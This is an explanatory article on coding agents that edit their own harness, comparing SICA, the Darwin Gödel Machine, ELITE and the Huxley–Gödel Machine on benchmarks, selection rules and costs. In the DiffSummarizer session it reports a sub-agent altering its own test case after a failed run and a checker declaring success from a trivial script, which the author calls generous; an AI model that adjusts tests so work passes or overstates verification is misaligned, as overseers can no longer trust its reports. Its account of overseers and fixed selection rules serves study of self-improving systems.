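# Coding agents that write tools into their own harness

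## What it means for an agent to extend its own harness

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It takes a request such as a bug report, looks through a code base, changes files and runs tests. Much of what it can do beyond producing text comes from ordinary code that people wrote around the model, and a coding agent can in principle work on that code too. Two experiments from 2025 tried this without retraining the language model. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that edited its own code over 15 rounds while its score on 50 bug-fixing tasks rose from 17 percent to a best of 53 percent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise from 20 to 50 percent for its system, the DGM, on a different selection of tasks from the same benchmark.

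### What the model does and what the harness adds

A language model turns input text into output text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes it as a stateless inference engine, which means nothing carries over from one call to the next unless another program stores it and feeds it back in.

Suppose a user reports that a function in a Python calendar library crashes on 29 February. A model that receives only this report can explain why leap days tend to break date code and write a plausible fix. But it cannot open the library, so it must guess the file name and the surrounding code, and it cannot run the fix.

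The harness fills these gaps. It is the code around a language model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a control loop, and many papers call it a "scaffold". With a harness, the leap-day repair goes roughly as follows. The harness assembles a first input from general instructions, the bug report, the location of the library and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to search the code for the name of the crashing function. The harness runs the search, appends the matching lines to the text so far, and calls the model again. The next output requests the file, and the one after that contains an edit, which the harness writes to disk. The model then outputs a request to run the tests. If they show that a second function relied on the old behaviour, there is another edit and another test run. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the harness enforces a limit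 (SICA's harness cancels an attempt after five minutes).

The harness must also detect tool requests in the model's output. In SICA, the model writes a tool's name and arguments between tags, and the closing tag halts generation. The harness parses the name, finds the matching code, runs it and adds the result to the text. Robeyns and colleagues chose XML over the more common JSON because JSON requires special escape characters inside quoted text, which is a nuisance when an argument is an entire source file.

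Small decisions of this kind affect whether a repair succeeds. The DGM's run starts from a human-written base agent whose file editor could only display or replace whole files. To correct one line in a 2,000-line file, the model had to output the entire file again, which is slow and expensive and gives it many chances to change something by accident. A better editor can therefore raise the score of an unchanged model. On some other tasks, the harness adds little or even does harm. When Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the starting agent averaged 76 percent across the two sets. One of the models it uses, o3-mini, scores 87 percent on the mathematics and 79 percent on the science when run alone at its high reasoning setting.

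### What a tool is in code

A tool is a function in the harness that the model can call by name. In the DGM the tools sit in one directory, and Zhang and colleagues require each of them to provide two functions. The first, `tool_info()`, returns the tool's name, a description in English, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. The second, `tool_function()`, accepts those arguments, does the work and returns a string. An invented search tool that meets this contract could be as short as this:

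```python
import subprocess

def tool_info():
    return {
        "name": "find_text",
        "description": "List each line in a directory's Python "
                       "files that contains the given text.",
        "input_schema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
                "text": {"type": "string",
                         "description": "Text to look for."},
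                "directory": {"type": "string",
                              "description": "Absolute path."},
            },
            "required": ["text", "directory"],
        },
    }

def tool_function(text, directory):
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["grep", "-rnF", "--include=*.py", "--", text, directory],
        capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout or "No match."
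```

In ordinary use, the model works from the first function and the harness runs the second. The English description therefore matters as much as the code, because the model may not use a tool whose description is vague. The description of the DGM's shell tool includes notes that state persists between commands and that there is no internet access, along with a hint on how to print lines 10 to 25 of a file with a standard Unix command. The hint is a workaround for the editor, which cannot show part of a file.

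Predicting whether a new tool will help is harder than it looks. In their instructions to the model that plans changes, Zhang and colleagues note that the agent readily uses common tools such as file editors, but may need explicit guidance in the prompt to use more specialised ones. They also note that a testing tool tuned to one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

### When a change to code is a change to the agent

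During the leap-day repair, the model might write a script that calls the faulty function with every date in a decade and prints the ones that crash. The script helps locate the bug, but the harness deletes the working directory when the task ends, so the agent starts the next bug report unchanged. If the agent instead generalises the script, gives it a description and saves it among its tools, it has one more tool available in every later task. The Python may be nearly identical in both cases, but only the saved version lasts beyond the task. Self-modification means an edit that an agent makes to its own harness and that persists in later runs.

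Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, put the distinction in symbols. They write the agent at round $t$ as

$$A_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is its stock of tools, memory, skills and context, $H_t$ the code and rules that organise its work, and $\theta_t$ the model's parameters. Work on a task yields an artifact $z_t$ (here, the repaired calendar library), a record of actions $\tau_t$ and feedback $f_t$ such as test results. An update procedure $U$ may then use the record and the feedback to propose a new agent:

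$$\tilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t).$$

If the system accepts the proposal, it becomes $A_{t+1}$; otherwise $A_{t+1} = A_t$. Fixing the bug changes only $z_t$. Self-modification of the harness changes $S_t$ or $H_t$ and leaves $\theta_t$ alone. (Zhou and colleagues reserve the word "harness" for a part of $H_t$. In the broader usage that Ren and colleagues describe, it takes in prompts, memory, tools and control logic together.)

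This definition doesn't require the edit to improve the agent's work. Zhou and colleagues call an agent a "self-evolving coding agent" only if reusing the retained change improves later work, as shown by a comparison with the earlier agent under similar conditions. One agent in their survey, CTIM-Rover, fails this test. It stored lessons from past tasks and retrieved them for new ones, but it did not outperform the version without that memory, probably because irrelevant memories interfered with its work. It seems better to ask first whether a change persisted and then, separately, whether it helped.

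Live-SWE-agent is a borderline case of persistence because it writes tools in the middle of a task and uses them mainly in later steps of that same task. Zhou and colleagues count this as reuse, but Ren and colleagues require that updates be meant to outlast individual tasks, which would exclude most of these tools.

### The two benchmarks

Researchers mostly score these agents on two public collections of tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug reports from Python projects such as the web framework Django, each paired with the code from before the fix. The agent must edit the repository, often in several files, and succeeds if the edited code passes tests that the agent cannot see. Human reviewers screened the tasks to remove unsolvable ones, though later audits still found faulty tests.

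Polyglot contains programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, most of which require writing a solution from scratch in a single file. Paul Gauthier built it to evaluate Aider, his own coding agent. Zhang and colleagues chose it partly because model developers are less likely to have trained on it than on SWE-bench. They scored only the first attempt, whereas the public leaderboard allows a second attempt after the agent sees the test results.

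### From proof to tests

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. Its most rigorous form is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2003 in *Gödel Machines*. As his essay on the history and prospects of AI, *2006* (2007), describes it, the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software, what is known about its environment, and a utility function that defines its goal. A proof searcher works systematically through pairs of a proof and a program. The machine uses a program to replace its current software only after the searcher finds a proof that doing so will increase utility.

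The current software includes the proof searcher, so the machine must prove that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. Schmidhuber concluded that each rewrite is globally optimal under the utility function, so the machine can't settle on a change that blocks a better one. The machine can rewrite every part of itself, including the proof searcher.

No one has built a full Gödel machine, which would have to prove that each change to itself is a net benefit. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For a coding agent, whether a search tool helps depends on how a particular model, given its training, responds to the tool's description across tasks that nobody has seen yet, and there are no axioms from which to derive that response.

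Language models made a looser version possible. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a utility function $u$, a candidate solution $s$ and a language model $L$, prompts the model for several better solutions, and returns the one with the highest utility:

$$s' = I(u, s, L).$$

An improver is itself a piece of text that a program can try to improve. Zelikman and colleagues defined its score $\hat{u}(I)$ as the average utility of the solutions it produces over a set of tasks, and then applied the improver to its own source code:

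$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

The group kept the model fixed and did not try to prove that any change was optimal. On a small puzzle about recovering a hidden rule from noisy strings of bits, the rewritten improvers did better with GPT-4, but scores fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improver that had evolved on this puzzle also beat the original on five other tasks, by widely varying amounts. Its score rose from 21 to 75 percent on 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 on an assignment problem. The experiment showed that a model can write useful code for calling itself, but the program being revised was still short and built for small algorithmic problems, much simpler than an agent that navigates a large repository.

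Two systems from 2024 came closer. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Hu, Lu and Clune, one agent designs others and tests them on a benchmark. The designer stays fixed, so its good designs never improve it. According to Robeyns and colleagues, it edits only one function, written in a language made for the purpose. Gödel Agent, by Yin and colleagues, does change itself while it runs. Robeyns and colleagues report that it uses special tools to read and adjust small parts of its logic, and that it was evaluated on questions in language understanding, mathematics and science rather than coding. They were arguing that SICA should count as the first self-improving agent of its kind, so they had a reason to define that kind narrowly, but the technical differences they list are real.

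SICA and the DGM, developed at about the same time, removed the separation between designer and worker. In both, a general coding agent edits its own Python repository with the same operations used to repair the calendar library. SICA began with a fairly elaborate harness that included several sub-agents and a monitoring process, while the DGM began with a shell and an editor. Each new version then runs on benchmark tasks, and its score replaces the proof used in the Gödel machine.

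A score is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only a sample of tasks, varies from run to run, and cannot rule out that a different edit would have eventually led to a better agent. Zhang and colleagues accept that a search guided by scores can get stuck, which is why the DGM keeps many past versions to build on. The DGM also revises less of itself than Schmidhuber's design would, because the agent cannot edit the procedure that stores agents and selects among them.

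The scheme also depends on an assumption that Zhang and colleagues state openly: an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself. They argue that this holds more naturally for coding agents than for earlier systems, because editing one's own repository is a coding task. The argument is good for implementation, but self-modification also requires an idea worth implementing, which an agent working from a bug report doesn't have to come up with. Zelikman and colleagues had already cautioned that an improver that does better on its tasks need not be better at improving itself. Robeyns and colleagues identified coming up with new, feasible modifications as a key difficulty for SICA. A poor early idea led to a long editing session and an expensive benchmark run, and variations on it tended to come back in later rounds.

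## Getting an agent to propose and write a change to itself

A round of self-modification starts with a parent agent that has already attempted some benchmark tasks and produces a child, a new, still unscored version of the parent's code. A model first has to find something worth changing in the harness. The parent then has to write the change without breaking the child's ability to edit code. Both steps depend on what the human-written base agent can already do.

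### Two base agents

The DGM's base agent has only a shell and a whole-file editor. It receives a single prompt containing the repository's location, the problem and some information about the tests. The model then chooses its own actions.

In SICA's base agent, a main agent receives the problem and can look at files, but it has no tools for solving the problem, so it must delegate to sub-agents. The harness calls these much as it calls tools, passing in arguments and getting text back. One sub-agent writes software, another solves general problems, and a third handles difficult reasoning with OpenAI's o3-mini (most of the others use Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The tools include opening, closing and overwriting files, a shell, a calculator, and a way to extract summary statistics about earlier versions. Robeyns and colleagues chose to use sub-agents partly because a self-modification can take the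 main agent about an hour. When a sub-agent finishes, the harness discards its working text and passes on only its answer, so the main agent's input grows more slowly.

SICA also has an overseer, a model that runs alongside the agents and checks on them every 30 seconds by default. It receives a record of which agent called which, with their messages and tool calls, and judges whether they are making progress. It can insert a message into a running agent's text or, after at least one warning, cancel the agent. One rule applies only to self-modification. If an agent editing its own code tries to test a new tool by calling it directly, the overseer must intervene at once, presumably because the running program still uses the old code. The agent has to launch a fresh copy of itself or write a test script instead.

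Zhang and colleagues kept their base agent simple so that self-improvement would be easy to see. A simple agent also commits the search to fewer design decisions. But many of the first features such an agent adds are ones a human developer would have given it anyway, such as a way to change a few lines of a file. A large gain from a low start is therefore weak evidence that the method can improve an agent that people have already refined.

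A rich start is closer to that practical case, and sub-agents make long editing sessions easier to manage, but it also builds in assumptions that may not suit the model. On SICA's mathematics and science questions, the main agent often handed the problem to the o3-mini sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids SICA later added to itself interrupted o3-mini's reasoning. The two starts are also more alike than they sound, because SICA, too, could only overwrite whole files at first. Much of its early improvement came from making file edits faster and cheaper.

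In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran their method, ELITE, from two starting agents: a base agent like the DGM's, and mini-swe-agent, an established open-source agent. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, the first agent's score rose from 60.0 to 85.6 percent and the second's from 71.7 to 83.3 percent. The runs used different language models, so the starting code may not explain why the first agent gained more. Mini-swe-agent also improved on tasks that were not used in the run, by 8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (four more of 50 tasks solved) and 6 on Polyglot (three more of 50).

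### Finding something to change

In the DGM, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, decides what the agent should change. It receives the agent's source code, the log of one failed attempt at a benchmark task, the resulting patch (a record of the lines added and removed), and the hidden tests and their results. It then fills in five fields: a summary of the log, a list of possible improvements, the improvement it has chosen, a suggestion for implementing it, and a description of it written as a GitHub issue, the format many software projects use to record bugs and requests. The harness passes only the implementation suggestion and the issue to the coding agent. The agent therefore gets the same kind of input as in an ordinary benchmark task, a repository and an issue to resolve.

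Under the prompt's rules, o1 should propose tools that work in any GitHub repository, without paths or other details from a particular project. If changing an existing tool would be enough, o1 should suggest that instead of a new tool. Zhang and colleagues also forbid loops with no exit condition, because an agent can get stuck in them. For the Polyglot runs, they added notes on how to nest the description of a tool's arguments and which keywords the format does not allow. These notes seem to list mistakes that had broken earlier child agents.

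The rule about generality matters because each diagnosis starts from a single failure. Suppose the agent failed to repair a bug in Django because it never opened the right file. A general search tool might help, and so might a hint about how Django arranges its files, but only the search tool would help on other projects. The rule excludes the hint, but it does not help o1 tell whether the agent regularly misses files or was just unlucky this time.

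Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, address this problem by comparing attempts. Their system sometimes gives the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks and asks for a common pattern. At other times it supplies an attempt at the same task by an agent from another line of descent, preferably one that succeeded. They support the idea with a simple model in which a harness consists of many components, some of them faulty. Evidence $E$ of type $\sigma$ leaves a set of suspects $C_\sigma(E)$. If $M(a)$ is the set of faulty components in agent $a$, and $s$ is the chance of repairing a faulty component once the editor picks it, then an edit fixes a fault with probability

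$$p_\sigma = s \cdot \Pr_{\ell \sim C_\sigma(E)}[\ell \in M(a)].$$

When a task fails, any component it requires could be at fault. If two tasks fail from the same cause, the fault must be in a component that both require. Suppose each task requires four components, one of them faulty, and the tasks share two, including the faulty one. Comparing the failures raises the chance of picking the faulty component from one in four to one in two. This works only if the failures have a common cause. The simulation that Liu and colleagues built on the model does not test that assumption, because it takes the size of the advantage as an input.

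In Liu and colleagues' experiments on a Polyglot subset, the agent's score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent with comparisons across both tasks and agents. It reached 79.7 percent without the comparison across tasks and 74.6 percent without the comparison across agents. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, an earlier system that uses neither, reached 77.9 percent. That is slightly above the 74.6 percent result, but the difference is only about two tasks and is probably noise. The full version's lead over the earlier system is much larger, though some of it may come from another change, which makes agents more likely to attempt tasks that other agents have failed. Liu and colleagues also caution that good evidence doesn't guarantee a good edit, since a language model still has to write it.

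ELITE uses no failure logs. The model reads the agent's current source code and a short history of past changes, then proposes seven improvements. Each proposal must include a limitation in the code, a mechanism to address it and completion criteria. The agent implements each proposal separately from the same parent, then combines compatible parts into one child. ELITE reached 85.6 percent on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, close to the 86.7 percent that Ren and colleagues obtained with the DGM from the same starting point and with the same model. The two methods differ in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the logs, but it does show that an agent can make large gains without them. One possible explanation is that a 2026 model has already learned what a good coding agent usually contains, and can spot what is missing by reading the code.

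### How far "self" applies

In the DGM's SWE-bench run, o1 decided what each change should be and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it. The agent could not edit o1's instructions, so the diagnosis step stayed the same however much the agent improved. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time, but they say nothing fundamental prevents the agent from analysing its own performance.

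An agent can use a second model and still be improving itself. SICA also consults o3-mini before choosing a change, but the sub-agents and prompts involved are part of the code that SICA can edit, so a later version could diagnose its failures differently. In the DGM, people wrote the diagnosis step and kept it fixed, so it is more accurate to say that the DGM's agents implement their own improvements than that they improve themselves.

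Some of the DGM's developers later came to a similar view. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the fixed diagnosis as a bottleneck and replace it with a "meta agent" whose code is part of the same editable program. The meta agent receives the code's location, past evaluation results and the number of rounds left, and may change anything in the program, including its own procedure for making changes. On Polyglot, this produced gains comparable to the DGM's, although nobody had tailored the procedure to coding, so the hand-written diagnosis seems to have been unnecessary, at least for coding tasks. People still wrote the rules for choosing parents and scoring children, and the agent could not change those rules in the main experiments.

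### Writing the change

Robeyns and colleagues print the log of a typical SICA session, in which the agent added a tool called DiffSummarizer to itself. The session took 617.5 seconds.

The main agent first called a sub-agent to explore the archive, which stores earlier versions and their scores. This sub-agent compared versions, looked at the problems with the best and worst results, and opened some documentation. It then consulted two reasoning sub-agents and returned a recommendation. Its work took 88.6 seconds and cost $1.21.

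The main agent passed the recommendation to a software developer sub-agent, which spent 331.2 seconds and $4.34 on it, by far the largest share of the cost. The developer read the documentation and the existing code for handling diffs, and about two minutes into the session it began to write code. Its first test run exposed a problem, which it attributed to the test case it had written, so it changed the test case. About a minute and a half after the first run, all the tests passed, and the developer recorded the new tool in the change log.

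Next, the main agent called a second software developer sub-agent to check the tool independently, which took 167.0 seconds and cost $0.39. This sub-agent tried to launch a new copy of the whole agent, as the overseer's rule recommends. The first attempt went wrong and the second failed after 120 seconds. The sub-agent then wrote a short script that called DiffSummarizer directly. The script ran in half a second, and the sub-agent reported success. Robeyns and colleagues describe this as a check that passed after an initial issue. That seems generous, because the script showed that the code ran, but the session ended without any complete run in which an agent used the tool on a task.

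The listed costs add up to a little over $6. The full 15-round experiment cost about $7,000, or roughly $470 per round, so nearly all of the money must have gone to scoring the agents.

### Children that can no longer edit code

A mistake in an agent's own editor is worse than one in an ordinary repair, which leaves a single bug unfixed, because it can leave the agent unable to repair anything, including the editor. The DGM therefore starts by running each child on ten tasks, and discards it if its code fails to compile or it can no longer edit a code base. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 children (51.3 percent) could still edit a code base.

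Zhang and colleagues compared this with two restricted versions of the system. In one, the original base agent wrote every edit, so better agents could not use their improvements to edit the next child. In the other, agents did modify themselves, but the system kept only the latest working version. In each of these baselines, 32.5 percent of the children could still edit code. The first comparison fits the claim that agents with better tools make more reliable edits to themselves. The second complicates that claim, because those agents could also build on their own improvements, yet they broke the same share of children as the fixed base agent. Having a choice of parents seems to matter as well. The percentages are only rough evidence, since one good or bad ancestor can pass its code on to many children.

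Ren and colleagues catch broken children with less compute. Before ELITE combines the seven versions, scripts check that each one compiles, imports correctly and still has the required functions. In one run, 41 of 48 children passed, and six of the seven rejections were false alarms from a type check. This pass rate is higher than the DGM's, but the test is easier and the model is newer. Serious damage still happened. In the first successful round of that run, one child scored 3.3 percent, while the other six scored between 76.7 and 83.3 percent.

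The combined child has to pass stricter checks, including a short trial of its tool calls. If it fails, ELITE keeps the parent. When Ren and colleagues removed all of these checks, the average score across three benchmarks fell from 76.1 to 52.0 percent. The base agent scored 62.7 percent, so reading the code carefully was evidently not enough to keep bad changes out.

### Ideas that come back

A change can work as planned and still be a poor idea. Robeyns and colleagues report that SICA kept returning to variations on its early ideas, and that a weak start, such as a fixation on caching open files, often lowered the quality of later changes. Failed versions stayed in the archive, where they could in principle have served as warnings.

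The search became narrow in SICA's main run. Of the 14 changes, at least nine concern editing files or handling differences between versions of a file. Three more added or refined a single tool for finding where code defines a name. The benchmarks may have contributed to this along with the agent's early ideas. Two of the four tested file editing and finding definitions, which gave the agent a direct incentive to keep working on both. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the run with the same benchmarks but different first ideas.

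To encourage variety, ELITE tells the model to avoid near-duplicates among its seven proposals and not to concentrate on one part of the harness without good reason. The average score across the three benchmarks rose from 70.5 percent with three proposals per round to 74.8 with five and 76.1 with seven, then levelled off at 75.6 with nine. Variety may account for the rise, but so may the extra editing work in each round. With the DGM's archive, a new edit can also avoid a bad theme by starting from an agent that never adopted it.

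## Choosing which modified agents to keep and build on

Going back to an older agent helps only if the system has a sensible way to pick one. After a few rounds, the archive holds many versions that differ by an edit or two, each with a score from a limited number of tasks. The system has to decide which version should edit itself next and how much to test each new child. Testing accounts for most of the cost, so these decisions largely determine how much the system can achieve on a given budget.

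### Building on the best agent so far

SICA gives every edit to the best agent it has found. After scoring agent $A_i$, it compares the utilities $U_0, \dots, U_i$ of all versions so far and picks

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_{0 \le j \le i} U_j.$$

The parent agent $A_{\hat{\imath}}$ studies the archive and writes $A_{i+1}$. If the new version is worse, SICA records it and the same parent tries again.

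"Best" does not simply mean the highest share of solved tasks. Robeyns and colleagues wanted agents that are also cheap and fast, so an attempt at a problem earns

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{300}\right)\right),$$

where $p$ is the score between 0 and 1, $c$ the cost in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds. If the attempt hits the 300-second limit, SICA halves the result.

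An agent that gives a wrong answer after 30 seconds, at a cost of $0.50, scores higher than one that finds the right answer but runs out of time after spending $2. The first earns nothing for the answer but almost full marks for cost and time, so its utility is 0.46. The second earns 0.50 for the answer, 0.20 for cost and nothing for time, and the timeout halves its total from 0.70 to 0.35. A wrong answer can outscore a right one only when the agent with the right answer times out, because a right answer within the time limit always earns more than 0.5 and a wrong one always earns less.

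The cost and time terms can also change which agent becomes the parent. In round 4 of SICA's main run, the share of bug reports solved rose from 22 to 38 percent, but the average cost per problem rose from $1.84 to $2.70, and scores fell on two of the other three benchmarks. If the four benchmarks count equally and no attempt times out, the published averages give a utility of about 0.60 for the agent from round 3 and 0.57 for the one from round 4. These rough figures suggest that SICA did not choose the agent that had solved the most bug reports so far, and used an older one as the parent instead.

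The rule limits the damage from a bad edit. In round 13, the share of solved bug reports dropped from 44 to 27 percent. By the same rough calculation, the agents from rounds 10 and 12 still had higher utilities, so one of them probably wrote the next version, which reached 53 percent. But an agent with a lower utility than its parent never edits itself, even if its code is promising.

### Giving weaker agents a chance

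The DGM draws its parents at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children. For an agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children (children that can still edit code), Zhang and colleagues calculate

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}.$$

Here $s_i$ rises with the score, $h_i$ falls with each working child, and $p_i$ is the agent's chance of becoming the parent. An archive of three agents might look like this:

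| Score | Working children | $s_i$ | $h_i$ | $s_i h_i$ | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 27% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 72% |
| 20% | 9 | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 1% |

The agent scoring 40 percent is by far the most likely parent because it has no children yet. Without the child count, the chances would be 61, 33 and 6 percent. Once the agent scoring 40 percent has two working children, its weight drops to 0.090 and the agent scoring 50 percent leads again. If cost and time were equal, SICA would always pick the agent scoring 50 percent.

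The same gain in score multiplies $s_i$ by more for a weak agent than for a strong one. Going from 20 to 30 percent multiplies it by 2.5, while going from 50 to 60 percent multiplies it by only about 1.5. Any agent with less than a perfect score can still be selected. The DGM draws two parents at a time on SWE-bench Verified and four on Polyglot, and it can draw the same agent more than once.

The DGM stores every child that can still edit code, whatever its score, and saves money by testing weaker children on fewer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that passes the ten-task check attempts another 50 tasks. If it solves more than 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts 140 more, for a total of 200.

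The random draw seems to have mattered in the SWE-bench run. The new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but both were ancestors of the run's best agent. A rule that always builds on the top scorer would have skipped both.

### Comparing the rules

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a greedy version of the DGM that always builds on the highest-scoring agent. They also ran the two restricted versions discussed earlier, one in which the base agent writes every edit and one with no archive. The table gives each version's best score in percent.

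| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Greedy | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but that is weak evidence for keeping many possible parents, because this version does not select on score. It accepts every working child, even one that scores far below its parent. The greedy version selects on score, and it gained nearly 17 points more on SWE-bench Verified. Choosing parents at random from the whole archive added another 10 points. On these figures, avoiding bad parents helped more than exploring unlikely ones.

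Zhang and colleagues present the greedy version as a replica of SICA's approach, but it is only a partial one because it ignores cost and time.

The versions also used very different amounts of money. The DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the fixed-modifier and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues give no cost for the greedy version. (SICA's $7,000 run is not comparable, since it had only 15 rounds and used a different mix of tasks.)

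Much of the DGM's extra $12,000 went on testing rather than more edits, since the DGM and these two baselines each got 80 attempts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350. At that rate, testing the DGM's 41 working children cost roughly $14,400, and testing the 26 from each baseline cost roughly $9,100. The 200-task tests probably account for some of the remaining difference, and the better agents also cost more to run.

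So the DGM was expensive partly because it succeeded. Still, the compared runs had the same number of edits but different budgets. The fixed modifier's gains tapered off early, which suggests more rounds would not have closed the gap. A run with the same budget as the DGM's would be better evidence.

Luck also has some effect on scores from so few tasks. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The greedy version's 30.0 percent is well below that range, but Zhang and colleagues give no comparable spread for it.

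### How far selection alone can raise a score

The best score can rise even if the typical edit doesn't help. In a hypothetical example, every edit is equally likely to raise or lower an agent's true score by 6 points, and the system measures scores perfectly. If each child replaces its parent, the average stays at the starting score of, say, 20 percent. If the system instead keeps the better of the two, the same edits raise the score by 3 points per round on average, to about 50 percent after ten rounds.

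*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs of the DGM and two variants, one with a fixed modifier and one without an archive. On SWE-bench Verified, working child agents scored an average of 1.1 points higher than their parents in the DGM run, 0.7 points lower with the fixed modifier and 0.1 points higher without an archive. The changes in the DGM run varied far more than their average, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. A typical edit in that run repaired about seven tasks and broke about six.

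He then simulated all three runs with edits whose true average effect was zero. The simulation used the measured spread, the measured share of working children and the DGM's rules for choosing parents. The median best score was 51 percent for the DGM, 44 percent for the fixed modifier and 24 percent without an archive. The real runs reached 50, 39 and 23 percent.

The simulation matches the observed results closely, but its settings came from the same logs, so it was unlikely to be far off. It shows that selection among edits that are useless on average is enough to produce the observed rise, but it doesn't rule out that good edits also contributed. The simulated results also varied widely, with 90 percent of the DGM runs ending between 37 and 65 percent.

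The analysis also bears on whether to choose parents by their scores. Children inherit much of their parents' lead. In the DGM run, when one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its child tended to score about 6.5 points higher. But He found no sign that higher-scoring parents wrote better edits. The estimated effect was slightly negative, with a confidence interval that included zero.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

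An agent's benchmark score measures how well it solves tasks now, but is a weaker measure of how well it edits itself or how easy its code is to extend. One agent might gain several points by attempting every task three times and choosing the best patch, which does little to improve its next edit to itself and makes every later test use more compute. Another might add a way to view part of a file, which could leave its score unchanged at first but make later edits to its own code more reliable.

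Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call this gap the metaproductivity–performance mismatch. Their group includes Schmidhuber, and their system, the HGM, judges an agent by its clade. The term comes from biology, where a clade is an ancestor together with all of its descendants. Ideally, the HGM would know how good the best agent in a clade will be when the search ends. For agent $a$, with final clade $C(a)$ and true score $U$, this quantity is

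$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right].$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Nobody can observe it in the middle of a run, so the HGM pools the test results of all the agents in the clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a) + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}.$$

Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children have solved 3 of 10 and 2 of 10. Agent B has solved 8 of 20, and its children have solved 7 of 10 and 6 of 10. A's own score is higher, at 60 percent to B's 40, but the HGM favours B because it compares clades (each agent together with its descendants). A's clade has 17 successes in 40 attempts (42.5 percent), and B's has 21 in 40 (52.5 percent).

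In the DGM, each working child makes its parent less likely to be chosen again, even if the child performs very well, but in the HGM, good children raise their parent's chances and bad ones lower them. Pooling also gives a steadier estimate, because it draws on more attempts (40 instead of 20 in the example).

The pooled figure is an average, whereas CMP concerns the best descendant, so a clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones could look mediocre. HGM reduces this problem by running more tests on agents that are doing well, which gives them more weight in the average.

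Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent counts, that tests are repeatable, that every edit uses the same amount of resources and that searching for proofs uses none. It applies to the true CMP, not the pooled estimate, so it explains where the idea comes from but does not guarantee that the HGM chooses well.

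After the runs ended, Wang and colleagues correlated the figure that each selection rule had used for an agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. The results give some support to the HGM's estimate. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA's rule, 0.29 for the DGM's and 0.78 for the HGM's. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.27, 0.38 and 0.63, in the same order. They left the best descendant's branch out of the HGM's estimate because including it would have made the prediction partly circular.

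Those figures give more weight to agents with more tests. With equal weights, the HGM's lead on SWE-bench Verified is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM, but its lead on Polyglot grows. Each correlation also comes from a different set of agents, because each method built its own archive. An agent's high score seems to be a weak guide to how well its descendants will perform, but it is uncertain how much better the pooled figure is.

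### Spending a limited number of tests

Always choosing the clade with the highest average would be risky early on, when each has only a few results. The HGM uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing among options whose value is uncertain. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution of plausible success rates and then picks the agent with the highest draw:

$$\theta_a \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(\tau(1 + n^C_{\text{success}}(a)),\; \tau(1 + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a))\right).$$

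With few results the distribution is wide, so an agent with a poor record can still win. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by what remains of it, and it narrows the distributions as the run goes on. In the example above, agent A would draw a higher number than B about one time in five at the start. With half the budget left it would do so about one time in ten, and with a tenth left, fewer than one time in 300. (Their children take part in the draw too, each with a clade of its own.)

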